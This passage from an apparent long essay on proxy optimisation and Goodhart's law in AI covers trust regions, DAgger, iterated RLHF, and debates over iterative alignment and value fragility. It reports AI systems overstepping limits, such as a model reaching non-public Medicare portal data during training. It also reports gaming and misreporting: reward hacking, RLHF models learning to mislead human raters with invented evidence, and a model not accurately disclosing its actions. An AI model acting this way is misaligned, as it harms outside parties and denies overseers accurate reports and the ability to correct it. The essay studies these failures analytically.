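Alexandrov and colleagues outline a proof that, from any starting design, the method brings the slope of the true objective arbitrarily close to zero. The proof requires a smooth objective that cannot improve without limit, surrogates with bounded curvature, and steps that each achieve at least a fixed share of the improvement a simple linear model would predict. The surrogate can be badly wrong far from the current design, because a small enough radius keeps the search where the surrogate is accurate. But the slope is also zero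 at a local optimum, so the method may stop at a good design when a better one lies elsewhere.

A poor ratio can also be a reason to change the surrogate. Alexandrov and colleagues suggest switching to a more accurate model that needs more computation when predictions fail, and perhaps to one that needs less when predictions are very good. They do not penalise results that are better than predicted, since these do not endanger the search.

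The trust-region method relies on two conditions that may not hold in other systems. First, nothing happens between checks, so a slow check delays the work but does no harm. Second, the detailed model is treated as the truth. If that model has errors, the method will still reliably find a design that scores well on it, but the design may not work well in reality.

### Small changes first

The AI safety researcher Stuart Armstrong has proposed something similar for an AI system whose only source of truth is human judgement. In his example, the system has seen surgeons cut out tumours, and each operation was scored by how few cancerous cells remained. The system could imitate the surgeons with a scalpel, use a laser, which would be more effective, or dissolve the patient in acid, which would remove every cancerous cell. The acid would score highest, though neither it nor the laser appears in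 the operations the system has seen.

Armstrong suggests that the system identify what else accompanies a high score, such as surviving the operation and living for years afterwards, and raise the score only while those associations hold. It should also start with small changes, increase them gradually, and ask people at each stage what they think of the changes so far and of those that might come next. It can become less conservative as it learns more about what people want.

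This resembles a trust region that widens as predictions come true, but without a formula for the radius or a proof that it works. Small steps help most when harm builds gradually, as with the farmer's fertiliser. Where the relationship between proxy and goal changes abruptly, a small step can cross the point of change as easily as a large one, though it usually goes less far past it. Asking people about changes before making them could help here, if they can foresee the result. Armstrong warns that a system could unintentionally describe its plans in ways that make people more likely to approve them.

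### Learning from an expert who keeps correcting

A system that imitates an expert has no proxy to push to extremes, but it can still end up in conditions its training did not cover. Someone who learns to steer only from recordings of a skilled driver never sees how to get back from the edge of the road, because the skilled driver never goes there. After one small mistake, the learner is in an unfamiliar position and likely to make another.

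*A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning* (Ross, Gordon and Bagnell, 2010) shows that if a learner errs with probability ε per step in the situations the expert encounters, it can make up to T²ε mistakes on average over T steps. Each step has a chance ε of producing the first mistake, which can lead to mistakes on every later step. With 100 steps and an error rate of one in 1,000, the bound is ten mistakes, although a learner that stayed in familiar situations would average only 0.1. If every step after the first mistake is also wrong, the average is about five.

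The DAgger algorithm (short for dataset aggregation) collects corrections for the situations the learner actually gets into. The learner first trains on an expert's demonstrations of the task. It then performs the task itself while the program records the situations it meets, and the expert says what he would have done in each. The learner retrains on all the data collected so far, and the cycle repeats. In early rounds the expert can take over the controls some of the time, so that a poor learner doesn't fill the data with situations a better one would never meet.

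If the learner's error rate is ε in the situations it produces itself, its extra cost is at most uTε, where u is the most that a single wrong action can add to the total cost if the expert takes over immediately afterwards. When an expert can always recover within a few steps, u is a small constant and the bound grows only in proportion to T. With u = 3, the bound in the example falls from ten to 0.3. But if one mistake can ruin everything that follows, as when a car goes over a cliff, u can be as large as T. The bound is then T²ε again, so feedback gives a better guarantee only where mistakes are recoverable.

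For DAgger itself, the theorem also requires at least roughly uT rounds, unlimited data in each round, and a training loss with a suitable mathematical form. Here ε is the error of the best single policy on the situations from all rounds combined. If the learner is too simple to handle both ordinary driving and recovery, that error stays high however many corrections the expert provides.

Ross and colleagues tested DAgger on a racing game whose track floats in space, so the kart can fall off. Training on more laps by a human expert did not reduce falls, because the laps were nearly identical and contained no recoveries. With DAgger, the kart almost never fell after five rounds of one lap each, and never after 15. In Super Mario Bros., a learner trained only on an expert's play often got stuck against obstacles. The expert always jumped from some distance away, so the data never showed how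 to get over an obstacle from right beside it. Training with corrections taught learners to free themselves.

In a third test, on recognising handwritten words, accuracy rose only slightly, from 83.6% to 85.5%. The learner's earlier guesses made up only a small part of its next input, so its mistakes did little to change that input. How much feedback helps therefore depends on how strongly a system's behaviour changes the conditions it operates in, and under hard optimisation that influence is usually strong.

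### Retraining reward models

The same idea applies to language models trained against a reward model. Once training has moved the language model's answers away from those the reward model learned from, engineers can collect new comparisons of the current answers, retrain the reward model and optimise the language model again.

Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi (2025) studied four such rounds in *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF* (reinforcement learning from human feedback). Like Gao and colleagues, they used a large "gold" reward model in place of human judges. In each round, it compared pairs of answers to 1,000 instructions. The proxies were reward models with 70 million parameters, and the language model had 410 million.

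With a single round, the gold score became negative once the KL divergence passed about 200 nats. After four rounds, it stayed positive even at high divergence if each round restarted from the original language model. The improvement levelled off after about three rounds, and some overoptimisation remained in every setup tested.

Pooling the comparisons from all rounds gave the best results. More data doesn't fully explain the improvement, because a reward model trained on only the latest 1,000 instructions, the same amount as in the first round, also did much better than the first round's model. Comparisons apparently help more when they cover the kind of answers that optimisation has begun to produce, as one would expect if extrapolation causes much of the decline.

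Restarting the language model each round also mattered. When each round instead continued from the previous round's model, the model overoptimised again in the second round, and its average gold score did not rise above zero in the third or fourth. A better reward model could not repair the damage from training against the earlier one. Blending the new language model with the one it started from worked better than continuing, but did not rescue the worst cases. Researchers can restart a model in the laboratory, but there is no equivalent for changes that a system has already made in the world.

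#### Updating during training

Feedback once per round may be too slow to correct a proxy. In *CoRe* (Su, Han and colleagues, 2026), the optimised system is a video generator, and the reward model scores unfinished videos in the generator's internal format. Scoring this way takes little compute, but it also lets training follow the reward model's errors very directly. When the reward model was fixed and no term kept the generator close to real videos, the output began to blur after 15 updates and had collapsed by 100, too soon for new human comparisons collected between rounds to help.

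Su and colleagues therefore update the reward model ten times for every update of the generator, using the generator's newest output. This was not enough on its own. In one version, the generator had to reach a fixed target score. The share of its videos with noticeable motion first rose from 68% to 84%, but 100 steps later it was 17%. Nearly still videos score well on consistency from frame to frame. When the generator learned at two-fifths of the original speed, the collapse took longer, but the share still fell to 19% by step 750.

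The version that worked compares each generated video with a real one for the same prompt and stops trying to raise the generated video's score once the two scores are equal. It also keeps the generator's internal features close to those of the real video. At the last test, over 80% of its videos had noticeable motion. If its step count includes the shared preparation phase, the generator had received at most 300 updates by then, compared with 550 for the slower of the two failed runs at its last test. That is too few to show that the method prevents collapse rather than postponing it.

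Frequent updates also helped in a test on mathematics problems. According to *Cooper* (2025), accuracy under a fixed reward model fell from 58% to below 52% at around step 120, while the reward model's scores jumped almost to the maximum. With a reward model that learned alongside the language model, accuracy ended at 58.05%. Someone who could measure accuracy and stopped the first run before the collapse would have done nearly as well, but the updates let training continue without the need to find the right moment to stop.

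*Mitigating Reward Hacking in Preference Reward Models with Evolving Penalties* (2026) leaves the reward model unchanged and adds penalties during training. A second language model looks through the answers that training is reinforcing, identifies tricks that earn undeserved rewards and writes a rule against each. A judge then checks new answers against the rules, and the system drops rules that the model being trained no longer breaks. The search for tricks runs alongside training to avoid delaying it, so each rule arrives some time after the trick has begun to earn reward. A faster optimiser would exploit the trick more before the penalty applied.

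None of these methods helps if the updates carry no new information about the goal. In their survey, Wang and colleagues conclude that reward signals generated entirely by the system itself often fail, and that human preference data is still necessary. They also warn that a language model and its evaluator can adapt to each other until they settle on a form of reward hacking that is harder to detect.

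Kwa has suggested that a reward model's errors might stay smaller than real differences in quality if the model is as capable as the system it scores and people keep updating it with new data. Wolf and colleagues' experiments do not test this, because their reward models were much smaller than the language model they scored. Their judge was also a model, which gave immediate feedback by fixed standards.

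## When feedback comes too late or is itself misleading

Human judges are slower than a gold model, and the system they are judging can mislead them. Outside the laboratory, feedback corrects a proxy only if four conditions hold:

- The failure is visible, so that someone who checks the results can tell that they have got worse.
- Someone sees it in time, before the optimiser has done most of the damage.
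- People can reverse the harm, or at least bear it.
- The optimiser does not prevent anyone from changing the proxy or switching it off.

A shop that pays its staff per sale meets all four conditions. Returned goods show up within weeks, refunds repair most of the harm, and the staff cannot stop the owner from changing how they are paid. But a factory that checks its exhaust by smell can poison its neighbours for years with an odourless gas.

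### Feedback is also a proxy

Anyone checking whether following a proxy did harm has to judge the results by some standard, and any such standard has Goodhart problems of its own. A manager who distrusts her sales figures may turn to customer ratings, but ratings are also a proxy for good service, and staff can beg customers for five stars. The blogger nostalgebraist calls this "recursive Goodhart's law" in an essay that Kaj Sotala (2020) shared on LessWrong.

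One reader objected that a goal can be well defined even if nobody can measure it. For example, a donor to a Covid-19 charity wants fewer actual cases, but the charity could lower the official count by bribing people not to report them. Sotala replied that fewer cases are probably a proxy for something else, such as fewer deaths, and that following this chain of goals far enough is likely to lead to something undefined. Abram Demski explained that the title uses the word "recursive" because a person who writes down a "true goal" next to a proxy has probably written down two proxies of different quality.

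Checking is still useful, because some proxies are much harder to exploit than others. Another reader recalled a professor who knew that his students studied past exams instead of the subject. The professor said that anyone clever enough to cheat on a good exam could have passed it honestly. A rough check can also be useful, as long as nobody optimises against it or against something that imitates it.

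### Training that misleads the raters

Gao and colleagues could not study the gap between what people approve of and what is correct, because they used a model in place of human raters. Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) measured that gap in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, using human raters and two tasks with known answers. In one task, a language model read a passage of about 5,000 tokens, chose between two answers to a question about it and argued for its choice. In the other, it wrote a program, which counted as correct if it passed all the tests for that problem. Each problem had 34 tests on average.

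The raters had three minutes to judge an answer and ten to judge a program, and they earned more for correct judgements. They did not know whether an output came from the model before or after reinforcement learning. For the questions, the researchers tried two reward models, one trained on people's judgements of similar arguments and the other on the preferences of chatbot users.

| Task and source of the reward | Rise in approval (percentage points) | Raters' error rate, before and after | Share of wrong outputs that raters accepted |
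|---|---|---|---|
| Questions, judgements of arguments | 6.0 | 42.9% to 58.5% | 41.0% to 65.1% |
| Questions, chatbot preferences | 9.4 | 40.8% to 48.2% | 46.7% to 70.2% |
| Programs, two simple tests | 14.3 | 31.3% to 45.7% | Up 18.3 points |

Correctness barely improved in any of the three cases. In the first, the raters ended up making more errors than they would have by tossing a coin. The last column covers only problems the model got wrong both before and after training, so a change in which problems it got wrong cannot explain the increase.

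If correctness stayed about the same, the other two columns also show which mistakes became more common. For programs, approval and errors both rose by about 14 points, so nearly all the new errors were wrong programs that raters accepted. In the first case, errors rose by 15.6 points and approval by only 6, so raters must have accepted more wrong answers and also rejected more correct ones, because training had made the arguments worse evidence of which answers were correct.

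The raters' comments suggest how this happened. The trained model invented or cherry-picked evidence for wrong answers and made consistent arguments with subtle errors about cause and effect. Its programs were harder to read and contained fewer of the mistakes people usually look for. Some were partly wrong but passed every test the raters wrote.

Wen and colleagues had too few human ratings to train a reward model for programs. In a pilot study, raters wrote an average of 2.4 simple tests per program, so the researchers rewarded the model when its program passed the two simplest tests. That reward correlated with human ratings at 0.59, nearly as high as the 0.63 between raters. Correctness correlated with the ratings at only 0.49. The reward therefore matched the raters' judgments well, including their oversights.

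The experiment used models with 7 billion parameters and 45 raters who worked under tight time limits. People with unlimited time had supplied the correct answers, so better feedback was possible but took longer. A company that paid experts to check slowly would probably see a smaller effect on tasks like these. Slower checking would not help with work that experts cannot judge reliably however long they take.

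*Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (2026) studied a related problem, with human and AI persuaders who argued for an assigned answer. The AI systems made outright false statements in 51% of their conversations, and the humans did so in 49%. Persuaders used misleading but technically true statements without any false ones in only 51 of 3,563 conversations. This is mildly encouraging, because a rater who can check facts would usually find a false statement when a persuader was being misleading. But nobody had trained these persuaders on the approval of the people they were trying to convince, and in Wen and colleagues' experiment, training seems to have removed the easiest mistakes to find.

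### The Medicare portal

In June 2026, an unreleased OpenAI model accessed non-public data in an Australian government portal for statistics on Medicare, the national health insurance system. OpenAI was training and testing the model on research questions, including one about government spending on medicines for skin conditions. IT-Online's *OpenAI promises to do better after Australian breaches* (2026) quotes the company as saying that its models are supposed to answer such questions from published statistics. If the model was scored only on its answer, the score did not measure how the model obtained it.

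Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* reconstructs what followed, using documents that the Australian government released in November. The dates are in Australian time, so the access is dated 19 June, though it was still 18 June in the United States.

| Date | Event | Days since the access |
|---|---|---|
| 19 June | The model accesses the portal | 0 |
| 12 August | OpenAI's security team has recorded the incident by this date | 54 |
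| 10 September | OpenAI emails Services Australia, the agency responsible for Medicare | 83 |
| 11 September | The agency's staff see the email | 84 |
| 15 September | The agency confirms the vulnerability and takes the portal offline | 88 |
| 19 September | The Prime Minister's office learns of the incident | 92 |

The failure was visible in OpenAI's records from the start, but nobody had checked them. The company began to review its earlier training and testing only after its agents attacked Hugging Face, an AI platform, in July. Without that incident, the Medicare access might have gone unnoticed for much longer.

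Better monitoring would have shortened only the first 54 days. Another 29 days passed between OpenAI's own record and its email, which it sent to an address for tip-offs from the public. During that time, the people who could close the portal did not know they needed to. Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI Shelves Next-Gen ‘GPT-6.1 Astra’ Over Safety Failures* reports that OpenAI has since installed software designed to flag unusual agent behaviour within 15 minutes. According to The Straits Times' *OpenAI contrite at Australian inquiry on breaches but avoids full public glare* (2026), the company's chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, told a parliamentary inquiry on 6 October that it now notifies affected parties immediately. The company was also reviewing tests dating back to November 2025.

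The first notice also differed from what OpenAI published later. In its email, OpenAI wrote that it had found no evidence that the model had accessed credentials, but in its statement at the end of September, as IT-Online reproduces it, it listed credentials among the things the model had retrieved. According to both accounts, the model did not access patients' records. Kwon told the inquiry that OpenAI had learned that "it is better to inform, even with partial information". OpenAI had already apologised for its response in *How we will do better for Australia* (2026).

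Because the portal held statistics, the agency could end the problem by taking the portal offline. With the same delays, a leak of medical records could not have been undone, because nobody can make a leaked record private again.

### A check before release

On 28 September 2026, OpenAI said it had shelved the release of GPT-6.1 Astra, which was planned for October. *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns* (Rai, 2026) reports that internal tests found more deceptive behaviour than in the previous model. In some tests the model did not accurately disclose what it had done, and it tended to go beyond its permitted tasks without asking. *OpenAI reportedly cancels GPT-6.1 Astra's release over deceptive behavior* (Moon, 2026) also reports that the model fell short of safety standards.

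In this case, OpenAI found the fault early enough to hold the model back before any customer relied on it, though this delayed the product. Asianet Newsable reports that the model was less prone to "laziness" than earlier versions, so a company that tested only for laziness would have seen progress.

But a check before release protects only the people who would have used the released model. The Medicare access happened during internal training and evaluation, when nobody had decided to release anything. An agent that can reach outside systems during training can do harm before release testing begins.

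Misreporting also threatens the condition that the optimiser leaves people able to correct it. A system can undermine correction without resisting being switched off, because users who receive a false account of its work have no reason to switch it off. OpenAI's testers could compare the model's account with what it had done, but ordinary users often cannot.

### The argument that iteration fails where it matters most

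Engineers in most fields try a design, see what goes wrong and improve it. The AI safety researcher John Wentworth argues in *Worlds Where Iterative Design Fails* (2022) that this will not be enough for AI. He reasons that people will probably fix the problems they can see and work on, so most of the danger lies in cases where this process fails. He concludes that people who want to reduce the risk should mostly work on those cases.

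Suppose, using invented figures, that iteration has a 90% chance of working, and that the risk of disaster is 1% if it works and 50% if it doesn't. The total risk is 0.9% + 5% = 5.9%, and about 85% of it comes from the cases in which iteration fails.

The feedback loop could break because AI systems suddenly become much more capable, or because a system deliberately behaves well until it is no longer under control. Wentworth thinks more ordinary failures are enough to break it. He imagines a software executive who pays developers to reduce the number of error messages on his dashboard. The developers stop reporting errors, the program fails silently and the customers' experience slowly gets worse. Nobody has to intend this, because the developers are paid for anything that makes the messages disappear.

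Wentworth considers reinforcement learning from human feedback "uniquely terrible" for the same reason. It fixes some problems, but it also selects for behaviour whose faults people systematically overlook, even when the system has little ability. Two years later, Wen and colleagues found roughly what he had predicted.

Some problems go unnoticed because nobody knows what to look for. In one hypothetical example, an AI system designs a cheap fusion generator that works as promised. Its owner shares the plans online without considering whether the design could be turned into a bomb. Testing the generator would not have prompted that question, and nobody can recall the plans. Leaded petrol is a real case. It made engines run more smoothly, but the harm to people became apparent only after decades of widespread use. A government can ban leaded petrol but cannot reverse the harm already done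 to people who grew up exposed to it.

Asking another AI system for advice helps only if people can tell good advice from bad. Wentworth describes a medieval lord who watches someone make gunpowder. One adviser tells him the powder will explode, and another tells him the ceremony lets people see distant places. The lord does not know enough to judge between them, even if they debate in front of him.

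His most basic objection, which comes from the AI researcher Paul Christiano, concerns goals that nobody can measure soon. People can learn by trial and error how to persuade Bob to vote for Alice, because his vote is easy to observe, but not how to help him decide whether he should, because no quick result reveals whether he decided well. A society that optimises the measurable version of each goal may notice the early failures and patch them. Christiano fears that the patches will eventually become too complex for people to work out, and that they too will then be selected by easily measured results.

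One objection is that organisations have always rewarded people for hiding problems, yet humanity has survived. Wentworth replies that humanity was hard to wipe out with twentieth-century capabilities. This answers the objection only if some uncorrected errors in more powerful systems would be fatal, which is a separate question. Past survival does at least show that people often recover from hidden problems after a disaster reveals them.

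### The case for iteration

Even if most of the risk lies where Wentworth says it does, effort may do more good elsewhere. *Creating worlds where iterative alignment succeeds* (2022) replies that people should try to make more problems suitable for iteration. In the example above, raising the chance that iteration works from 90% to 92% lowers the total risk by about one percentage point, while reducing the risk in the cases where iteration fails from 50% to 45% lowers it by only half a point. It is an open question which of these is easier to achieve, and Wentworth's premises do not determine which one to work on.

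The essay also doubts the alternative, which is to get a design right by reasoning alone. Every argument about the real world contains small errors, and over a long chain of steps they accumulate until the conclusion is unreliable. If each step has a 98% chance of being right and nothing tests the intermediate results, a 50-step argument has only about a 36% chance of being sound.

Iteration also lets researchers find faults in weaker systems, while the faults still take little work to study. With about 150 hours of human work, Wen and colleagues found that training led two small models to mislead raters. Wentworth can cite this result as proof that the fault appears even at low ability, but researchers also did not have to wait for a powerful system to discover it. Even if a failure at some critical stage would be unacceptable, researchers could still learn from earlier failures.

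A developer can also release a system in stages. If a fault causes visible harm once in 10,000 uses, a trial with 10,000 uses has a 63% chance of revealing it, and a trial with 30,000 has a 95% chance, so developers can often catch it before most of the public is exposed. Staging helps much less with harm that takes years to appear, as with lead, or that occurs only under conditions missing from the trial.

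The strongest safeguard is a measure that the optimiser has had no chance to exploit. If raters accept 65% of wrong answers, and a second check independently misses 30% of them, only about 20% get past both. If the second check misses only answers that the raters also accept, 30% get past both. Using an AI model as the second check doesn't guarantee independence. *A Plausible Explanation Is Enough to Mislead Multimodal Judges* (2026) compared 41 ways of writing explanations for AI judges of questions about images. The amount of persuasive rhetoric a technique used had almost no correlation with how much it lowered the judges' performance, so filtering out flattery and appeals to authority would not have protected them.

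An independent measure also stops being independent once it is used in training. Wentworth thinks one of the most likely failures is that a company sees problems and trains until it no longer sees them. GPT-6.1 Astra could become an example, since Asianet Newsable reports that OpenAI plans further reinforcement learning on the same base model.

Suppose half of all retrained versions of a model have a certain fault, and a test catches nine in ten of the faulty versions and passes all the others. If a company keeps the test out of training and releases the first version that passes, that version will be faulty about 9% of the time. If the company trains the model on the test instead, and 60% of faulty versions then pass, the figure rises to 38%. Training on the test could still be worthwhile if it made the fault much rarer, but it would have to reduce the share of faulty versions from one in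 two to one in seven to get back to 9%.

*Worlds Where Iterative Design Succeeds?* (2025) considers whether iteration could make an optimiser accept correction. Developers would start with a fairly powerful AI system that is more or less under control and is "corrigible", meaning that it lets people correct it, in situations like those in its training. They would then try to extend this corrigibility gradually to unfamiliar situations. The essay leaves open whether that would work, and warns that trying to build a corrigible superintelligence would be reckless. The difficulty is again extrapolation, because good behaviour in familiar situations is itself a proxy for good behaviour elsewhere.

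### Evidence that would separate the two views

The two sides expect different results when developers compare a quick check with a thorough one that they never use in training. If iteration works, scores on both checks should improve from one round of training to the next. If training hides faults, only scores on the quick check should improve, as happened with Wen and colleagues' hurried raters. Evidence that raters with more time, or with reliable tools, stayed accurate as models became more capable would support iteration.

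Developers could also test whether the faults of weaker systems predict those of stronger ones, by writing down which faults they expect before they test each new model and then counting the ones they did not predict. The evidence so far is mixed. In Gao and colleagues' experiment, a larger language model overoptimised at almost the same point as a smaller one, but Pan and colleagues saw sudden drops in larger networks that results from smaller ones gave no reason to expect.

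The case for iteration also depends on how faults are found. It would be stronger if routine monitoring caught a growing share of incidents before they affected outsiders. OpenAI's tests caught the problems in GPT-6.1 Astra before release, but the company's discovery of the Medicare access depended on an earlier incident. Known incidents are a poor guide to hidden ones, however, and testing reviewers with planted faults can give false reassurance. Wen and colleagues tried a detector that had scored 99.3% at identifying deliberately planted flaws, where guessing would score 50%. It did no better than chance on misleading answers that had arisen through ordinary training.

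When two teams search the same records separately, the overlap between their findings can give a rough estimate of how many incidents both missed. If one team finds 20 incidents, the other finds 15 and 10 appear on both lists, a standard estimate of the total is 20 × 15 / 10 = 30, which is five more than the teams found together. If the teams tend to overlook the same kinds of incident, the true number is higher.

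## Does a small error in an AI's values lead to disaster?

Faults that people fail to correct matter most if some of them are fatal. A long-standing argument holds that even a slight error in the values of a powerful AI system would be. It has four premises:

1. The system's values will differ at least slightly from ours.
2. It will optimise for them extremely hard.
3. Slightly different values, optimised that hard, lead to very different outcomes.
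4. Nobody corrects the system or stops it first.

Here human values are the goal V, and the AI's values are the proxy U. Writers on AI risk call the third premise value fragility. The premises depend on each other, because a smaller error usually does the same damage only under harder optimisation, which may give people more time to notice the error.

### Yudkowsky's case

Eliezer Yudkowsky argued in "Value is Fragile" (2009) that the future will contain almost nothing of worth unless a detailed and reliable copy of human morals shapes it. Joe Carlsmith gives three of his examples in *An even deeper atheism* (2024). A civilisation without boredom might repeat one perfect experience forever. One that did not care about contact with reality might put everyone in machines that simulate a good life. One that did not care about consciousness might fill the universe with flourishing that nobody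 feels. Yudkowsky thought that more than one such loss would be fatal by itself, but not that every one would.

His claim depends on how the parts of value combine. In the recommender example, utility was a sum, so a feed with no well-being could still be worth something. Suppose instead that the feed's value is the geometric mean of its four attributes (the fourth root of their product), with the same budget of 100 for the sum of their squares. An AI maximises the same product, except that it raises well-being to a power w, the weight it gives to well-being. If w is 1, its values match the designer's.

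| Weight on well-being (w) | Other three attributes, each | Well-being | Value to the designer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| 0.5 | 5.35 | 3.78 | 4.90 |
| 0.01 | 5.76 | 0.58 | 3.24 |
| 0 | 5.77 | 0 | 0 |

Halving the weight on well-being loses the designer 2% of the value, cutting it to a hundredth loses 35%, and only leaving well-being out altogether loses all of it. Yudkowsky's three examples are all omissions, and Carlsmith reports the researcher Katja Grace's objection that these are rather specific ways for values to be slightly different.

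Yudkowsky has at times made a broader claim. He wrote that if an exact specification of worthwhile happiness took 1,000 bytes, random changes to it would quickly destroy the value of what an AI built from it. This measures an error by how much of the text changes. But one of the specification's 8,000 bits might determine whether the AI maximises happiness or minimises it, so an error that is tiny by this measure can greatly change what the AI pursues.

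Yudkowsky now relies less on the claim that a small error in an AI's values would lead to disaster. In a later essay, Carlsmith quotes him as saying that *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, the 2025 book he wrote with Nate Soares, does not press that claim hard, because current methods are too crude to get an AI's values so nearly right. He expects the values to look roughly right in training but to have their maximum somewhere very different.

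### Why training leaves an error

The first premise is the easiest to defend. Maier, Maier and David (2025), in *Take Goodhart Seriously*, challenge what they call the Objective Satisfaction Assumption, the belief that training produces a model that satisfies its stated objective. They divide the gap between the trained model and the best possible one into three parts:

- Approximation error, because a model of limited size cannot represent every function.
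- Estimation error, because the training data are a finite and often biased sample of the situations the model will meet.
- Optimisation error, because training stops before it finds the best model of that size.

None of the three errors can be negative, so the assumption holds only if all are zero, which never happens in practice. Estimation error matters most for values, because it changes what the model learns to aim at. Many different functions fit the same finite data, so a model that learned to recognise insects from photographs taken among leaves may fail when the background changes. The stated objective is also only a proxy for what the designers want, so a model that satisfied it perfectly would still have slightly wrong values.

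This shows that an error exists but not how large it is. A classifier violates the assumption whether it mislabels one image in a million or half of them. Maier and colleagues also note that even one person's preferences are seldom consistent enough for a single function to describe them. If so, no AI can have exactly the right values, but an AI that departs from one consistent version of human values has not necessarily made a mistake.

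They also argue that strong Goodhart, where further optimisation actively harms the goal, is a plausible default for general-purpose AI, because the error can grow in any of the many directions the objective leaves open, so its tail is unlikely to be lighter than the goal's. They do not prove this. The theorems they build on, by El-Mhamdi, Hoang and Majka, cover particular distributions, and in those cases selection does worse than a random pick only when the error depends on the goal.

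Their analysis also concerns how hard training optimises a model, whereas the second premise is about how hard the finished system optimises the world. An image classifier, for example, can be trained hard without optimising anything very hard itself.

### How much optimisation is fatal

If an AI's values are very different from ours, even mild optimisation is enough to cause trouble. A system whose only goal is to make paper clips will produce little that people value, even if it optimises only weakly. An AI with values similar to ours will make most ordinary choices as we would, and the difference matters only when it searches far beyond those choices. For example, an assistant with a slightly wrong idea of helpfulness may behave just like a properly helpful one as long as it answers everyday questions.

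Vojtěch Kovařík and his co-authors draw attention to an ambiguity here. These two claims sound alike:

- For each wrong goal, there is some amount of optimisation that is fatal.
- There is one amount of optimisation that is fatal for every wrong goal.

The second claim implies the first, but not the reverse, as the farmer's fertiliser shows. If he spreads x bags, his proxy is x and his extra harvest is x − cx², so more than 1/c bags leaves him worse off than using none. That threshold is 20 bags if c is 0.05, 1,000 if c is 0.001 and a million if c is 0.000001. Enough bags will do harm whenever c is above zero, but no fixed number does harm for every such c. A farmer who can never buy more than 500 bags is safe if c is 0.001.

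Suppose that each wrong goal becomes fatal at some amount of optimisation pressure. If there are finitely many wrong goals, and the harm never reverses as pressure rises, then the largest of those amounts is fatal for all of them. But that amount might be more than any real system could apply.

The first claim alone therefore does not imply that an actual AI will cause a disaster. Showing that also requires an estimate of how far off the AI's values are and how much optimisation it can apply. The first claim is still a warning against continuing to increase an AI's power while leaving its error unchanged, since the AI will eventually pass the fatal amount of optimisation if that amount is within reach.

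An AI's values can also limit how hard it optimises. A system that wants at least one paper clip gains nothing by making more, although it might still put great effort into making certain that the first one exists.

### What "small" measures

Carlsmith thinks extremal Goodhart is the nearest thing to a formal argument for the third premise. If the AI's values and ours stop being correlated outside the familiar range, the best outcome by its values would be no better by ours than a random one, and a random arrangement of matter contains almost nothing that people care about. He calls the argument imprecise and says it needs a much fuller account of when and why the correlation breaks down.

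The earlier results support that caution. If the errors are independent of the goal and have heavy tails, hard selection does bring the goal back to its population average, but if the tails are light enough, the goal keeps improving. How bad a random outcome is also depends on the values in question. For example, someone who cares only about preventing suffering would have little objection to a lifeless universe.

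Grace's wider objection is that a concept an AI learns from examples may be close enough to ours to avoid disaster. An image generator trained on photographs of faces includes noses, even though nobody specified that faces have them. A system trained on large amounts of human writing might likewise learn that boredom and consciousness matter to people, along with everything else they value.

The usual reply is that an AI's values shouldn't be judged by how close they are to ours in ordinary cases. An image generator produces typical faces, and nobody asks it for the possible image that scores highest on its concept of a face. In his later essay, Carlsmith draws the same contrast between recognising unusual photographs of cats and making the most cat-like image possible. He suspects that the second task needs a far more accurate concept, but he finds it unclear how to test an AI system on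 that task. The system gives a sensible answer when asked for such an image, while a direct search for the highest score might find something bizarre.

The reply does not mean that only perfect values are safe. Suppose the AI's values differ from ours by at most δ for every outcome it can reach. Let x′ be the outcome it chooses and x* the best one for us. Then

V(x′) ≥ U(x′) − δ ≥ U(x*) − δ ≥ V(x*) − 2δ

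The first and last steps hold because the two sets of values never differ by more than δ, and the middle step holds because the AI ranks x′ highest. We lose at most 2δ, however hard the AI optimises. On a scale from 0 to 100, if the error never exceeds 1 point, we lose at most 2 points.

Now suppose that the AI's values match ours exactly except on one outcome in a billion, and that it gives its highest score to the worst of those exceptions. A test on a million random outcomes would miss the fault 99.9% of the time, and nobody can check every outcome. A perfect optimiser would still choose that worst outcome. This error affects a far smaller share of outcomes than the first, but the largest error an optimiser can reach matters much more than the typical one.

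Such an example can be constructed for any set of human values, but this does not show that training is likely to produce one. The dispute is therefore about generalisation: whether a concept that fits the training cases still fits the outcomes that a much stronger search would reach. A search for high scores favours outcomes that the concept does not fit, as in Goodhart's Curse.

#### Fragility between people

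Carlsmith points out that the extremal argument, if it is right, should also apply between people, because nothing in it is specific to AI. Classical utilitarians, who want the most happiness, and negative utilitarians, who want the least suffering, agree about most everyday choices. But with unlimited power, classical utilitarians would fill the universe with bliss, while negative utilitarians would be content to leave it empty. People's values also change over time, so a person might not trust even a slightly older version of himself with the future.

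One possible conclusion is that nobody should have that much power. Another is that the argument is flawed, because it implies that every other person's ideal future is worthless, which most of us don't believe. Carlsmith thinks that a great many people would do far better than a paper-clip maximiser. A defender can reply that AI systems differ from people much more than people differ from each other. This is plausible, but then the argument depends on the size of the difference, when it was meant to show that even a small difference leads to disaster.

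### A small reward for the wrong step

Two recent papers prove that slight or ordinary errors in an AI's values can be disastrous under stated conditions. The first is about mistaking a means for an end, which is an easy error to make. If Alice chooses vegetables over ice cream, she may like the taste, or she may dislike it and choose them for her health. An AI that learns from her choices can wrongly conclude that she values eating vegetables for its own sake.

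In *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends*, Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2025) study this with a three-state model. The states can be pictured as an athlete's days, each spent waiting, training or racing. On most days she waits, which is worth 0, but each day there is a small chance that a race comes up. She must then train for a day, which she dislikes (−1), before the race, which is worth a large amount, M. After the race she goes back to waiting. She can also keep training for as long as she likes. The worst possible plan is to train forever, which averages −1 a day.

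Suppose the daily chance of a race is 1% and M is 1,000. A full cycle lasts 102 days on average and yields 999, or 9.8 a day. An AI plans her days with a proxy that is correct for waiting and racing but scores a training day at +10, which is 1% of the value of a race. Under this proxy, racing whenever possible scores (10 + 1,000)/102 = 9.9 a day and endless training scores 10, so the AI keeps her in training forever. If the proxy had scored a training day at 9.8 instead, the AI would have chosen the best plan, which is to race whenever possible.

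The paper defines the error more generally as using a proxy that mixes a state's reward with its value. Reward is what the state is worth in itself, while value also includes the future rewards it makes more likely. The share of value in the mix is β. According to Theorem 1, for any minimum set on β, the agent ends up with the worst possible average if M is large enough and races are rare enough.

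Every error, however small, is ruinous in some environment, but each environment has a threshold below which an error does no harm. With the figures above, the threshold is a β of about 1.1%. The agent does perfectly well below it and as badly as possible above it. If the chance of a race falls to one in 10,000 and M rises to a million, the threshold drops to about 0.01%.

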